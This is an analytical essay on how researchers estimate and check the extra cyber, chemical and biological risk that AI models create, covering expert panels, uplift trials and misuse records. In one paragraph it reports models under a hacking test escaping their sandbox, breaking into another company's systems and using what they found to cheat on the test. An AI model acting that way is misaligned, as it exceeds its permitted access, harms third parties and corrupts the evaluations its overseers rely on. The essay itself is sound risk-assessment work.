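Further trials could still settle much of the dispute about ordinary criminals, if researchers designed them to measure the quantities that risk models use. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from a Washington research institute, recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can achieve with and without a given model. For SaferAI's four factors, a trial could supply the following:

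| Factor | What a trial could measure | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | How many more beginners get past the first step | How many of them would turn to crime |
| Attempts per actor | Time spent on each attempt, including failed ones | How criminals would use the time they save |
| Probability of success | Success at each step among those who completed the previous one | Defences that the exercise doesn't include |
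| Damage per success | Very little | Ransoms, repairs and lost business |

To find out whether benchmark scores predict uplift, researchers would also have to repeat the trial with several models with different scores. If people gained steadily more from models with higher scores, SaferAI's experts would have data to start from. If two models with similar scores helped people by very different amounts, the benchmark would be a poor indicator of uplift. RAND's participants used a mixture of models, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved about a fifth of Cybench, to GPT-5, so the overall result doesn't correspond to any one score.

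Researchers need about 200 participants in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 10 to 20 percent, by the usual standard of statistical significance. That is 400 people for one model and one level of skill, compared with RAND's 157 in total. Aguirre and colleagues suggest concentrating on bottleneck tasks, where a small amount of help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. They also want researchers to standardise their measures, which would make it possible to combine small trials.

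The exercises would also need to be harder. Sperisen and colleagues think tests should include people who actively defend the target, although this costs more and makes the result depend on the defenders' skill. UK AISI has used models on a real system, but for defence. Its *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which staff used AI to look for mistakes in the setup of their own research platform.

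Realistic tests can also be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models taking an internal hacking test had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CSIS, they obtained information there that helped them cheat on the test. Cheating would have made their score a poor measure of how well they could do the assigned tasks, but the break-in showed that they could attack a real company.

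## How cyber risk models are checked

A cyber risk model usually produces an estimate in dollars per year, and there is no known correct value to check it against. Researchers can ask a specialist to review the inputs, check whether different people give similar estimates, check whether different methods give similar totals, or compare predictions with what attackers later do. The first three checks can catch mistakes, but only comparison with real events can show that a model is accurate, and researchers have had few events to use so far.

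### Three planted errors

SaferAI tested its review process by planting errors in a ransomware scenario. The team changed three of the scenario's 12 probabilities, wrote a plausible reason for each false number, and sent the whole set to one of its cybersecurity reviewers. Murray and colleagues report in their methodology paper that the reviewer objected to all three false numbers.

| Step of the attack | Original value | False value | Reviewer's response |
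|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code on the victim's computers | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator-level control | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting files to use for extortion | 90% | 25% | Not likely to be much of an obstacle |

One reviewer catching three false values is limited evidence for the team's conclusion that the process works as planned, at least for cyber risks. A reviewer who notices only half of all errors would still catch all three one time in eight. This reviewer also knew that the scenario might contain false values, and so probably read it more suspiciously than usual. The published log doesn't give the reviewer's opinion of the nine genuine values. If the reviewer thought several of those were a little high too, the objections to the false ones would be much weaker evidence of an ability to spot errors.

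Murray and colleagues say each comment puts the reviewer closer to the original value than to the false one. That is true of the first step, where 60 percent is nearer to 50 than to 85, and clearly of the third. For the second, "a little high" could mean 85 percent as easily as 70.

The test illustrates why each value is worth reviewing separately. Multiplying the three original values gives a combined chance of about 32 percent, and the false ones give about 19 percent. One error was 65 percentage points, but two errors raised the result and the other lowered it, so someone who checked only the final figure might have found it reasonable.

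Reviewing values one at a time can miss problems that appear only when the values are considered together. For the cyber report, one specialist checked all the uplift estimates from the simulated experts for implausible numbers. The results still showed a fall in risk for two scenarios, partly because the estimates had narrower ranges than the baseline, although each range may have looked sensible by itself.

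### Human and simulated experts

Only nine of the 43 specialists SaferAI approached joined its expert panel, and the 34 who didn't may have had different views. SaferAI checked whether the panel's experts were less confident when they disagreed with the others. For each expert, it compared the width of the ranges with the distance between the expert's best guesses and the group average. The correlation between the two varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts gave narrow ranges even when their best guesses were far from the average.

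An expert who is confident but disagrees with the group isn't necessarily wrong. They might have spent years investigating ransomware gangs, for example. But a few answers look like mistakes. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all five specialists on the simulated panel, each with a different background. SaferAI compared the panel's answers with those of the human panel for the one ransomware scenario that both had estimated. The simulated panel's probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human ones on average and never differed by more than 15 percent. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of criminals or the damage per attack, were often lower, by up to 70 percent. The two panels' estimates of how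 much AI raises total risk could differ more than tenfold.

Such a large gap is possible because three of the four factors in SaferAI's equation are quantities, and the equation multiplies them. If the simulated answers were 60 percent lower for each of the three, the total would be

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4 percent

of the human total, or about 16 times lower. A comparison limited to probabilities would have made the simulated experts look like a good substitute for people. SaferAI relied on them for the other eight scenarios.

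It isn't clear which panel was more accurate. Murray and colleagues think the simulated experts may have underestimated the risk, but the humans may equally have overestimated it. The instructions may partly explain the difference between the panels. The prompt in the methodology paper included an instruction to account for "real-world friction", such as the time people lose when AI makes errors, and a statement that this makes failure more likely. The simulated experts later cited friction as a reason why AI might make some skilled attackers less effective, an opinion that may have come partly from the prompt.

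In other tests by SaferAI, the simulated experts could tell from descriptions which Cybench puzzles were harder, and they generally estimated more uplift from more capable AI. Their estimates also moved in sensible directions when the attackers became more skilled or the defences stronger. When they estimated uplift from two different benchmarks for the same AI models, the results were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. Passing these tests is necessary for an estimator to be useful, but one could pass them all with numbers that were far too high. The team also compared the simulated experts' trends and reasoning with those of two groups of human experts. They closely matched only one group, and the difference from the other still needs explaining.

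### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose several experts estimate how many attacks a group will attempt in a year. Part of each expert's error is individual, and part is an error they all share, perhaps because they read the same misleading report. If the individual errors are independent, the typical error of the group's average is given by

(typical error)² = (shared error)² + (individual error)² ÷ number of experts

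If the experts share an error of 30 attacks and each has an individual error of 60, one expert would typically be off by about 67 attacks and the average of nine experts by about 36. Adding more experts would never bring the error below 30.

GovAI defends group estimates by citing research in which they outperformed individual ones, and says that both random and systematic errors tend to cancel out. Systematic errors cancel out only if people are biased in different directions. Cybersecurity specialists may share biases because they follow the same news, and the members of SaferAI's panel also started from the same baseline figures.

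The problem is probably worse for five characters played by one language model, because their knowledge of cybercrime comes from the same training data. Their answers varied less than the humans' did, which Murray and colleagues say might reflect genuine agreement or just a lack of variety among the characters. A second round of estimates didn't noticeably improve the results, whereas human experts usually learn from one another.

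### Whether experts should estimate the total directly

SaferAI asked its experts narrow questions, such as how likely a criminal group would be to complete one step of an attack with AI's help, and then calculated the damage itself. A commenter on a forum post about the project argued that it would be more accurate to describe the AI to the experts and ask them how much damage it would cause in a year.

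The critic's main concern was that the calculation leaves out how people would respond to changes in attacks and losses. If a type of attack becomes very profitable, many more criminals will attempt it. If victims lose too much money, they will spend more on defence, and the easiest targets will run out. Governments or AI companies might intervene, and defenders might use the same AI to find flaws in their own software first. An expert who estimates the total can allow for all of this, at least roughly. The expert can also use everything known about a particular AI model, not just its benchmark scores, which the critic doubted were a good guide to the potential impact of a system like Claude Mythos Preview.

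SaferAI's researchers replied that experts had found narrow questions easier to reason about and had agreed on them more easily. They also cited a textbook on expert judgement, which refers to studies from the 1980s and 1990s that support breaking a quantity into parts. They accepted that these studies might not apply to their kind of model, and they weren't sure whether better answers to narrow questions would make up for the errors from combining them.

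The critic thought easier agreement was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree on every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps lead to the total, and a formula chosen by the organisers hides that disagreement. For example, two experts might both think that AI will double the success rate of ransomware against today's defences, but one expects companies to improve their defences and bring the rate back down, while the other expects them to do nothing. SaferAI's models assume that defences don't change, so both experts would supply the same input and the result would be a doubling that only one of them expects.

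The researchers answered that people who disagree about a total may only have imagined different attacks. People interpreted even the researchers' narrow questions differently. The researchers could represent some of the missing links with a copula, a statistical tool that makes two uncertain quantities tend to rise and fall together. But someone would have to estimate the strength of each link, and a poor estimate might make the model worse.

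The best argument from SaferAI's researchers is that a single total comes without an explanation. With a detailed model, a company can see which step contributes most to the increase in risk, and a reader who disagrees can point to a particular number. The critic also wanted experts to explain their reasoning, and would use data on narrow questions to inform a broader judgement. By the end, the two sides' views were fairly close. SaferAI's researchers agreed that the biggest drawback of their models is probably that they are static, and said they would like to use direct estimates to calibrate the detailed models. They hadn't done so because of the time and the cost of paying experts.

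GovAI used both methods in its study of computer worms. It gives similar reasons for building a risk model, and adds that direct questions have the advantage that the answers don't depend on the researcher's formula. If direct answers differ systematically from the calculated ones, the experts may disagree with the formula.

GovAI's survey results count against relying on direct questions alone, because the wording of a direct question seems to matter as much as the decision to ask one. When the researchers asked about the total damage from worms in a year without further AI progress, the answers were about ten times the historical average. Respondents saw the total their answers implied and could change it, so arithmetic errors alone don't explain the gap. The researchers also asked directly for the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage. Those answers imply more believable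 annual damage of $2.4 billion for the median expert and about $1 billion for the median superforecaster.

GovAI rejected the higher figures after comparing them with real worms. It had no record of worms built with AI-written exploits, so a similar gap in estimates for those worms would have been much harder to resolve. In a fair test of the two methods, one group of experts would estimate totals and another would estimate the separate steps, both for attacks whose results researchers will learn within about a year.

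### The record of capability forecasts

GovAI also asked when AI would first enable a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to write the powerful exploits that a destructive worm needs. The median expert answered 2031 and the median superforecaster 2029. Both forecasts predate Claude Mythos, and GovAI's researchers now call them conservative.

In their July report, they judge that the forecast's condition had not been met, because no version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards was publicly available. They find it hard to rule out that an unprotected version, free for anyone to download, would meet it, but they haven't investigated the model's exploit abilities in depth. The forecast combines what AI can do with who can get access to it, and separate questions would have been easier to score. Forecasters may have expected the ability much too late and been about right on access.

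One event happening earlier than forecast also isn't much evidence of poor judgement. A forecaster whose median estimate is 2031 thinks there is an even chance it will happen sooner. Over many such forecasts, about half of the events should happen before the stated date, so it takes a long record to tell whether someone's dates are consistently too late.

GovAI's damage estimates assume that AI has the ability, so they could be right even if respondents were wrong about when it would arrive. The date still matters to a company deciding when to build safeguards, because one that had planned for 2031 would have had almost nothing ready in 2026.

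SaferAI links its estimates to what an AI can do rather than to a year, so fast progress can't prove them wrong.

### Which predicted kinds of uplift have appeared

Modellers can compare their predictions with records of real misuse. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They sorted the users' requests using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that divides attackers' behaviour into 14 broad aims, or "tactics", and hundreds of specific techniques. SaferAI built the steps of its risk models from the same 14 tactics.

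Most of the activity was in the early stages of an attack. About 69 percent of the accounts used AI to develop tools, mainly malicious software, and 84 percent used it to avoid detection. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used it to move between computers inside a victim's network.

In SaferAI's models, five tactics contributed most to the change in attackers' chance of success: getting into a network, running malicious code, gaining higher privileges, moving between computers, and causing the final damage. Anthropic's users rarely asked for help with some of these, but the mismatch may come partly from differences in how the two studies count. SaferAI often treats preparation as certain to succeed, and records better preparation as a higher chance of success at a later step. If a criminal uses AI to write malicious software that antivirus programs miss, Anthropic counts that as developing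 tools and avoiding detection, while SaferAI counts it as a better chance of running the code. Attackers could also ask for help with a step often and gain little from it.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's intent and skill, how much the AI could contribute, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months to 56.1 percent in the second. Requests also shifted somewhat from building tools to working inside networks the attacker had already entered.

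The share of riskier accounts may have risen because Anthropic got better at finding them, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. The study's 832 accounts include only banned accounts on which investigators had enough detail. If Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at finding and documenting riskier accounts relative to others, the share would have risen by this much with no change in behaviour. The shift in what attackers asked for is some evidence that behaviour did change, but the same selection could affect that too. The study also doesn't report how often attacks succeeded or what the attackers would have managed without AI.

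The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, and SaferAI expect AI to help with much the same things. According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. Telecompaper's *NCSC highlights growing threat of AI-enabled cyber attacks* lists ransomware, the exploitation of software flaws and the deception of employees among the activities the agency expects to grow. These are expert judgements about the future, so they add to the other estimates but can't be used to check them. According to NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, the agency's assessments draw on classified intelligence, so it may have better evidence than it publishes.

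The table compares SaferAI's results for the AI of 2025 with what has appeared since.

| Kind of uplift | SaferAI's result | Evidence since then | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | More attacks in most scenarios, especially email fraud and data theft | More incidents and insurance claims in autumn 2026 | How many would have happened without AI |
| Efficacy | A higher chance of success in seven of nine scenarios | More requests for help inside victims' networks | Failed attacks, both with and without AI |
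| Target | No clear sign for ransomware, a possible one for electricity companies | Warnings about critical infrastructure | Whether the same groups have moved to larger victims |

The best match is email fraud, where SaferAI found the largest increase in total risk from 2025-level AI. The insurer Coalition later saw a 30 percent rise in claims for business email compromise, a closely related crime. But Anthropic saw requests for help with phishing fall by 8.6 percent between the two halves of its study. Both could be true if fraudsters used other companies' models or no longer needed much help.

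The match between model and evidence is worst for espionage. In SaferAI's model of spying by a leading state, AI at the 2025 level slightly reduced the number of attacks, their chance of success and the damage they did. Yet Anthropic reported in 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored spies had used AI for most of a campaign that broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Guru and colleagues gave these spies the maximum score of 100. One campaign can't show that AI made the spies more successful, and they may not have been at the top level of RAND's scale. But at least one well-resourced group thought AI was worth using for most of an operation, which is hard to reconcile with the simulated experts' view that it would mainly be a hindrance.

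This campaign also exposes a weakness in comparing attacks by their steps. The spies used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many. The spies were unusual because their AI agent carried out one stage after another and decided what to do next with little human direction. The ATT&CK catalogue has no category for this autonomy. In SaferAI's equation, it might appear as more attempts per attacker, but only if the experts considered it in their estimates.

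### Why a rise in attacks does not isolate AI's effect

The broker Marsh counted more than twice as many incidents among its clients in late October as in late May. AI models improved a great deal over the same months, but the timing alone does not show that they caused the increase.

Murray and colleagues explain that AI ability and attack counts are both changing quickly, which makes it hard to attribute a given rise in attacks to a given level of AI. They advise analysts to record the best closed model and the best open-weight model at every point in time, because criminals can use them in different ways. Even with such a record, analysts would have to account for other changes, such as police breaking up gangs, new software flaws becoming public and companies putting off buying new equipment. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations with old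 weaknesses that AI can now find and exploit. If a criminal uses AI to exploit a weakness that should have been fixed years ago, both the AI and the neglect contributed to the attack.

Attack counts can also rise because defenders detect and report a larger share of attacks, just as reported losses rise when more victims complain. But AI could increase the number of attacks while reducing the share that gets recorded, since avoiding detection was the most common use of AI among Anthropic's banned accounts.

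Many attacks that involve AI would have happened without it, so counting them measures how widely criminals use AI, not how much uplift it gives them. Suppose investigators find that criminals used AI in 300 of 400 attacks. If 280 of those 300 would have happened anyway, AI added 20 attacks.

A better approach would compare crimes that AI should help with and crimes that it shouldn't. If the first kind rose by 40 percent and the second by 25 percent, the estimate of AI's effect would be

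1.40 ÷ 1.25 = 1.12

or an increase of about 12 percent. This assumes that both kinds of crime would have grown at the same rate without AI. It also fails if criminals give up one kind for the other, which they might well do if AI made it more profitable.

### Predictions that events could prove wrong

One reason to put numbers in a risk model is that they are easier to prove wrong than words such as "significantly", as Murray and colleagues argue. If a model predicted ten times the baseline damage and consistent yearly estimates showed no change, its developers would have to re-examine it. Yearly totals vary too much to reveal smaller effects, so SaferAI looks for more specific predictions.

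In the paper's one example, SaferAI expects a "substantial increase" in double extortion attacks per criminal group once AI can solve all of BountyBench, large enough for companies that track cybercrime to see. In double extortion, criminals lock a victim's files and also threaten to publish stolen copies. The prediction usefully names a crime and a level of AI ability, but "substantial" is as vague as "significantly". A more precise version would give a number, a date and a data source.

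Criminals might also make the test misleading by changing their methods. In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues mention that the Cl0p group, once known for double extortion, increasingly steals data without locking files. If other groups did the same, double extortion could decline even while AI made extortion as a whole more common. Large companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon see enough attacks to measure changes in a single step of an attack, and that measurement would depend less on what the criminals do afterwards.

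The British warning about critical infrastructure will be even harder to score. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) reports that Britain "should be prepared" for such an attack. AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) says the country "will likely" face attacks by 2028, while Telecompaper says it "could". A year without an attack would still be consistent with "could". Anyone scoring the warning would also have to decide whether a failed attempt counts and how much of the work AI must do for an attack to be "AI-powered".

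SaferAI also hopes to use experiments. The team would pre-register its predictions, publishing them before an uplift study began so that nobody could adjust them afterwards. Murray and colleagues think this may be the least noisy test available. Experiments have a clear advantage over attack counts because their organisers control who gets AI. But it isn't always obvious how to turn a risk model's output into a prediction about a study. For example, RAND's trial tested novices and people with some technical skill, while SaferAI's human experts estimated the abilities of an established ransomware group.

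Researchers could also use such studies to check whether experts' confidence in their estimates is justified. If an expert gave 20 ranges and was 80 percent confident in each, about 16 should contain the measured result. If only ten did, the expert was almost certainly overconfident, and modellers could widen that person's other ranges. Researchers couldn't check estimates of the number of criminals or the damage per attack this way, because trials can't measure those quantities. SaferAI's human and simulated experts disagreed most on quantities like these.

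## How far the method carries over to chemical misuse

The four-factor equation applies to chemical attacks as well as it does to ransomware, but the numbers it needs are harder to find. SaferAI could start from an estimate of 700 ransomware criminals, and GovAI from a list of 17 major worms. Chemical attacks are far rarer, and governments have good reasons to keep information about failed ones secret.

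No quantitative risk model of AI-enabled chemical misuse appears to have been published, whereas Murray and colleagues built nine for cyberattacks. The public work on chemistry consists mostly of tests of AI models' knowledge and reports that describe the danger in words. Many sources also group chemical weapons with biological, radiological and nuclear ones (CBRN), so a finding about the whole category may rest entirely on biology.

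### Obstacles that software does not remove

Chin points out that a cyberattack can take place entirely on computers. A chemical attack also requires physical work, and good advice helps with only part of it. Suppose an attacker has a 50 percent chance of getting the necessary knowledge right and then a 2 percent chance of completing the physical work. The overall chance of success is 1 percent. An AI model that supplied perfect knowledge would raise it to 2 percent. If the model's advice also doubled the chance of completing the physical work, the overall chance would be 4 percent. A test of the model's knowledge can't show whether 2 or 4 percent is closer to the truth.

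Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, apply this reasoning to terrorism in general. They multiply the rate of attempts, the rate of success and the severity of an attack. They judge it "likely or probable" that AI help with planning will increase the first two, but call an increase in severity only "a realistic possibility", because AI does not remove major barriers to carrying out an attack. These phrases come from a scale that British intelligence analysts use, on which "likely" means roughly 55 to 75 percent. The percentage expresses confidence that a factor will rise, and Kempkey and colleagues warn that it does not measure the size of the rise. Their judgements therefore cannot supply values for the equation. Kempkey and colleagues also assume that terrorists will get hold of sufficiently capable AI.

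The practical obstacles may shrink too. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) requested from a group of scientific advisers, pays particular attention to laboratories that combine AI with automated equipment and remote access. These laboratories are still most common in advanced research, but they are becoming easier to buy, and they reduce the need for skills that people learn only by practice. A risk model that treated the practical obstacles as fixed would gradually come to underestimate the risk.

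Automation could also change the signs that inspectors look for. But the advisers expect AI to help inspectors find anomalies in governments' declarations and to improve the detection of chemicals. The chance of stopping an attack could therefore rise or fall. The executive summary describes all these effects without estimating their size.

### A worked example from biology

Chin gives the closest thing to a public pathway for chemical misuse, but it is very general. The hazard is an AI model with CBRN capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The detailed example that follows is biological and shows where safeguards could go, both in the AI system and later in the pathway, but it includes no probabilities.

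For a model with numbers, the closest published work is also about biology. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates how often an individual or a very small group might cause an epidemic. The model has six parameters:

people with a given level of training × share able to make a virus × share who would not be stopped × share who would try that year × chance that an epidemic follows × deaths in the epidemic

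Righetti makes separate estimates for biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, for people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and for everyone else. This avoids a weakness of GovAI's later worm model, which gives everyone in a class of attackers the same skill.

To meet the definition of the AI advance, AI would have to enable an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates in a randomised trial to make a virus as complex as influenza. It would also have to help produce attack plans that a panel of experts judged satisfactory. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates.

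| | Yearly chance of such an epidemic | Expected deaths per year | 90 percent interval for deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti, baseline | 0.15% | 2,000 | 146 to 35,000 |
| Righetti, with the AI advance | 1.0% | 14,000 | 1,200 to 305,000 |
| Reviewers, baseline | 0.1% | 2,000 | 100 to 68,000 |
| Reviewers, with the AI advance | 0.6% | 8,000 | 550 to 250,000 |

Righetti concludes that the advance would add 12,000 expected deaths a year if nobody took further precautions. The reviewers' medians imply half that. In both intervals for the world with the advance, the upper end is more than 250 times the lower end, a wider range than in GovAI's worm study.

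The figure of 14,000 is also the median of the simulated results, not their average. One result in twenty is 305,000 or more, and those results add over 15,000 to the average. The average is at least 22,000, even if the other results are as low as the published percentiles allow. A government that wants to minimise expected deaths should use the average.

None of these numbers apply to chemistry. Most of the deaths in the model come from contagion. An attack has about a 20 percent chance of growing into an epidemic, and an epidemic kills about 2.5 million people. A chemical does not reproduce, so these last two parameters have no chemical counterpart. The earlier ones don't carry over either, because the share of graduates who could make a virus is weak evidence of how many could carry out a chemical attack. Righetti limits the model even within biology, writing that anthrax and state programmes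 need separate analysis.

The structure of Righetti's model is more useful, because a chemical model could also sort people by training, use a few broad parameters and define the AI advance by the result of a trial. Righetti put the model online so that readers could enter their own assumptions. A chemical version could also be put online for this purpose without describing any technical step.

### Putting a price on deaths

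A chemical or biological attack harms people primarily through death and injury, while SaferAI's cyber models measure harm only in money. Righetti converts between the two by treating 12,000 deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion, or roughly $8.3 million per death.

Economists often base such figures on what people will pay to reduce a small risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $83 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $8.3 million to prevent one expected death. With a common unit, companies can compare hacking with chemical weapons, as Koessler and colleagues want them to.

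The calculation leaves out injured survivors, who could far outnumber the dead in a chemical attack, and the cost of closing and cleaning the affected places. Poorer people can pay less to avoid the same risk, so a figure based on what people pay puts a lower value on their deaths unless the analyst uses one value for everyone. A society may also regard one disaster that kills 12,000 people as worse than 12,000 separate fatal accidents, but simple multiplication gives both the same total.

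Converting deaths to dollars can also change which events count as catastrophes. California's law sets one threshold at 50 deaths and another at $1 billion in damage. At $8.3 million per death, 50 deaths would come to about $415 million. If the law had only the dollar threshold, an attack would have to kill about 120 people to reach it. Keeping the two thresholds separate avoids this problem.

Righetti's use of the dollar figure is questionable. The report suggests that the AI advance would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which it gives as $100 billion. But that definition describes how bad an outcome is, whereas Righetti's $100 billion is an average over many years, about 99 in every 100 of which would see no such epidemic. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would clearly be severe without any conversion into dollars, but it is unclear how likely one has to be before a company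 must act.

### Baselines from very few attacks

To estimate a historical baseline, an analyst counts past attacks and divides by the number of years. The count for cybercrime is large, and the main problem is unreported cases, but the count for chemical attacks is so small that chance alone makes the result very uncertain. Suppose a record contained three relevant attacks in 50 years. The best estimate would be about one attack every 17 years, but the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about one every 80 years to one every six.

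The analyst also has to decide whether to count attacks by governments, failed attempts and attacks that hurt only a few people. A stricter definition matches the scenario better but leaves fewer cases. Chin's historical example, the American anthrax letters of 2001, was one of the worst biological attacks ever, yet it killed five people and infected 17 others, so a list limited to attacks with more than 50 casualties would leave it out. Such a list might well be empty, but that wouldn't mean the risk is zero. If the true rate were 6 percent a year, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance of 50 years without an attack.

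Where there is no precedent, Righetti uses case studies and "reference classes", sets of comparable events from other fields. The choice of class is a matter of judgement, as are most of the other inputs. Righetti mentions two analyses of nuclear terrorism, by Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, that used similar models but reached vastly different conclusions.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic objection to relying on the past. People tend to infer future risks only from past experience, which the paper calls the Lucretius problem. It argues that the main weakness of current risk analysis is that nobody can list the possible catastrophes, so there is nothing to assign probabilities to. It proposes systematically inventing and refining catastrophic scenarios, and combining that work with quantitative estimates.

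The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, argues that it should do the same for the most severe AI risks. This precedent shows that institutions can work with invented scenarios, but not that their prices are right. Analysts can use a scenario to make a reasonable estimate of what an attack would cost, since they know how many people are in a place and what hospital care costs. Estimating how often attacks will happen is harder, and adding detail to the scenario doesn't help and may even make an unlikely attack seem likely.

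### What the public evidence on uplift covers

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested AI on chemistry separately from biology. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers more than 30 AI systems, includes a chart comparing models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols for each of bacteriology, virology and chemistry. Writing a protocol is more demanding than answering a quiz because the AI has to produce a plan. But the test measures only the quality of the document, so an uplift study would be needed to find out whether a less skilled person could use it to do the work.

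Much of the other evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses five sets of chemical questions and tasks, including 675 multiple-choice questions on toxicity and safety. It tests both AI models' chemical knowledge and how readily they refuse to share it. It associates this knowledge mainly with the early phases of a chemical threat, ideation and design, which is a sensible limit on what the scores mean. It also says that people could use the knowledge for harm without extensive laboratory infrastructure, but a test of knowledge provides no evidence about that.

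The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer AI model, provides less varied evidence on chemical weapons than on biological weapons. For biological weapons, it draws on tests of knowledge, tests of Beam as an agent, Beam's refusals and a human uplift trial. For chemical weapons, it relies on a multiple-choice test and says that a higher score does not by itself demonstrate an operational capability. The test also doesn't show whether Beam would give hazardous help in a conversation.

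The biological conclusion also depends on the baseline. The report finds that Beam adds no material danger compared with open-weight models. Suppose an attacker would succeed 1 percent of the time without AI and 3 percent of the time with either an existing open model or Beam. Beam then adds nothing compared with the open model, but both add two percentage points compared with no AI. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts the usual comparison with sources such as the internet and scientific literature, but warns that an existing, unaddressed risk does not justify adding a similar one.

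The same paper cites a 2022 result in which a model designed to find medicines generated 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours, some of which it predicted would be more toxic than known chemical warfare agents. The result shows that the software could be turned to a harmful purpose, and people often quote it as evidence of chemical risk. But the output was a list of predictions, so it doesn't show how many people could make any of the molecules, or whether the limited choice of existing chemicals had ever held attackers back. The OPCW's advisers also think such tools could help the organisation anticipate threats that its lists of controlled chemicals don't yet cover.

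Other findings cover biology and chemistry together, so they don't show whether AI helps equally in both. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026) notes that the International AI Safety Report 2026, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with contributions from 100 experts, deals with biological and chemical risks in one section. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report finds that general-purpose AI can produce laboratory instructions, help with problems in experiments and answer technical questions. It also finds substantial uncertainty about how much this increases the real risk, because of practical barriers.

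The evidence that terrorists are interested in AI is stronger than the evidence that it helps them with chemistry. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, interviewed former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, who said they had begun using AI years earlier. Juelich also describes an American government test in November 2026 in which four leading chatbots produced viable plans for terrorist attacks. The examples were bombings and strikes on the power grid. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effect of AI on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. These accounts are compatible, because a group can use AI every day for messages and planning without getting closer to a chemical weapon.

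### Results that nobody publishes

The UK AI Security Institute says it mainly shared its results with the government and AI companies before it published the trends report, which contains a selection of aggregated results. The public evidence on chemical uplift is therefore probably incomplete. Officials may have seen convincing evidence of uplift, or convincing evidence that there is little, and outsiders can't infer either from the lack of published results.

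Keeping a quantitative model secret removes much of the reason to build it, because outsiders cannot dispute particular numbers. But a chemical model as detailed as SaferAI's cyber models would identify the steps at which most attackers fail and estimate how much help they would need to get past those steps, so publishing it could aid attackers.

One compromise is to publish the totals, the intervals and how much the reviewers disagreed, but keep the individual steps confidential. Readers would then have to trust the reviewers, so it would help to know how reliably they catch errors. A government could repeat SaferAI's planted-error test on a larger scale, using a classified chemical model, and publish only the share of errors the reviewers caught.

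### Checking a model without incidents

Years without an attack are weak evidence about whether a chemical risk model is right. Suppose major attacks would occur once every 50 years on average without AI, and AI doubles that rate. The chance of a decade without a major attack would fall from about 82 percent to 67 percent, so such a decade would only slightly favor the lower rate. One or more attacks in the decade would be less than twice as likely at the higher rate. Chemical attacks are much rarer than cybercrime incidents, so the model has to be checked mainly through expert review and experiments.

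Expert review has an unimpressive record on this subject. Righetti cites a 2005 survey in which experts put the chance of a CBRN attack somewhere in the world within five years at 50 percent. No outcome could prove a single 50 percent forecast wrong, and scoring it would require deciding how small an attack still counts. The close match between Righetti's baseline and the reviewers' is also weaker support than it looks, because the reviewers gave their numbers while reviewing Righetti's analysis. GovAI avoided this problem in its worm survey by withholding the authors' estimates from the experts.

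Experiments provide firmer evidence, but only about parts of the chain. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends human uplift studies for CBRN weapons because catastrophic events are hard to measure. Researchers cannot let volunteers attempt a whole chemical attack, but they could compare people with and without AI on a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty, or have experts grade written plans that no one carries out.

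Results from separate tests are hard to combine because the combined effect of AI depends on whether the same people pass both. Suppose 20 percent of people pass a practical test without AI and 40 percent pass with it, and a separate planning test with other volunteers gives the same figures. If success on one test is unrelated to success on the other, the share who could do both rises from 4 to 16 percent, a fourfold increase. If the same people pass both tests, the share only doubles, from 20 to 40 percent. The two studies can't distinguish these cases because nobody took both tests. Giving the same volunteers several harmless tasks would cost more, but it would measure the share who can do them all, which is the figure used in the risk model.

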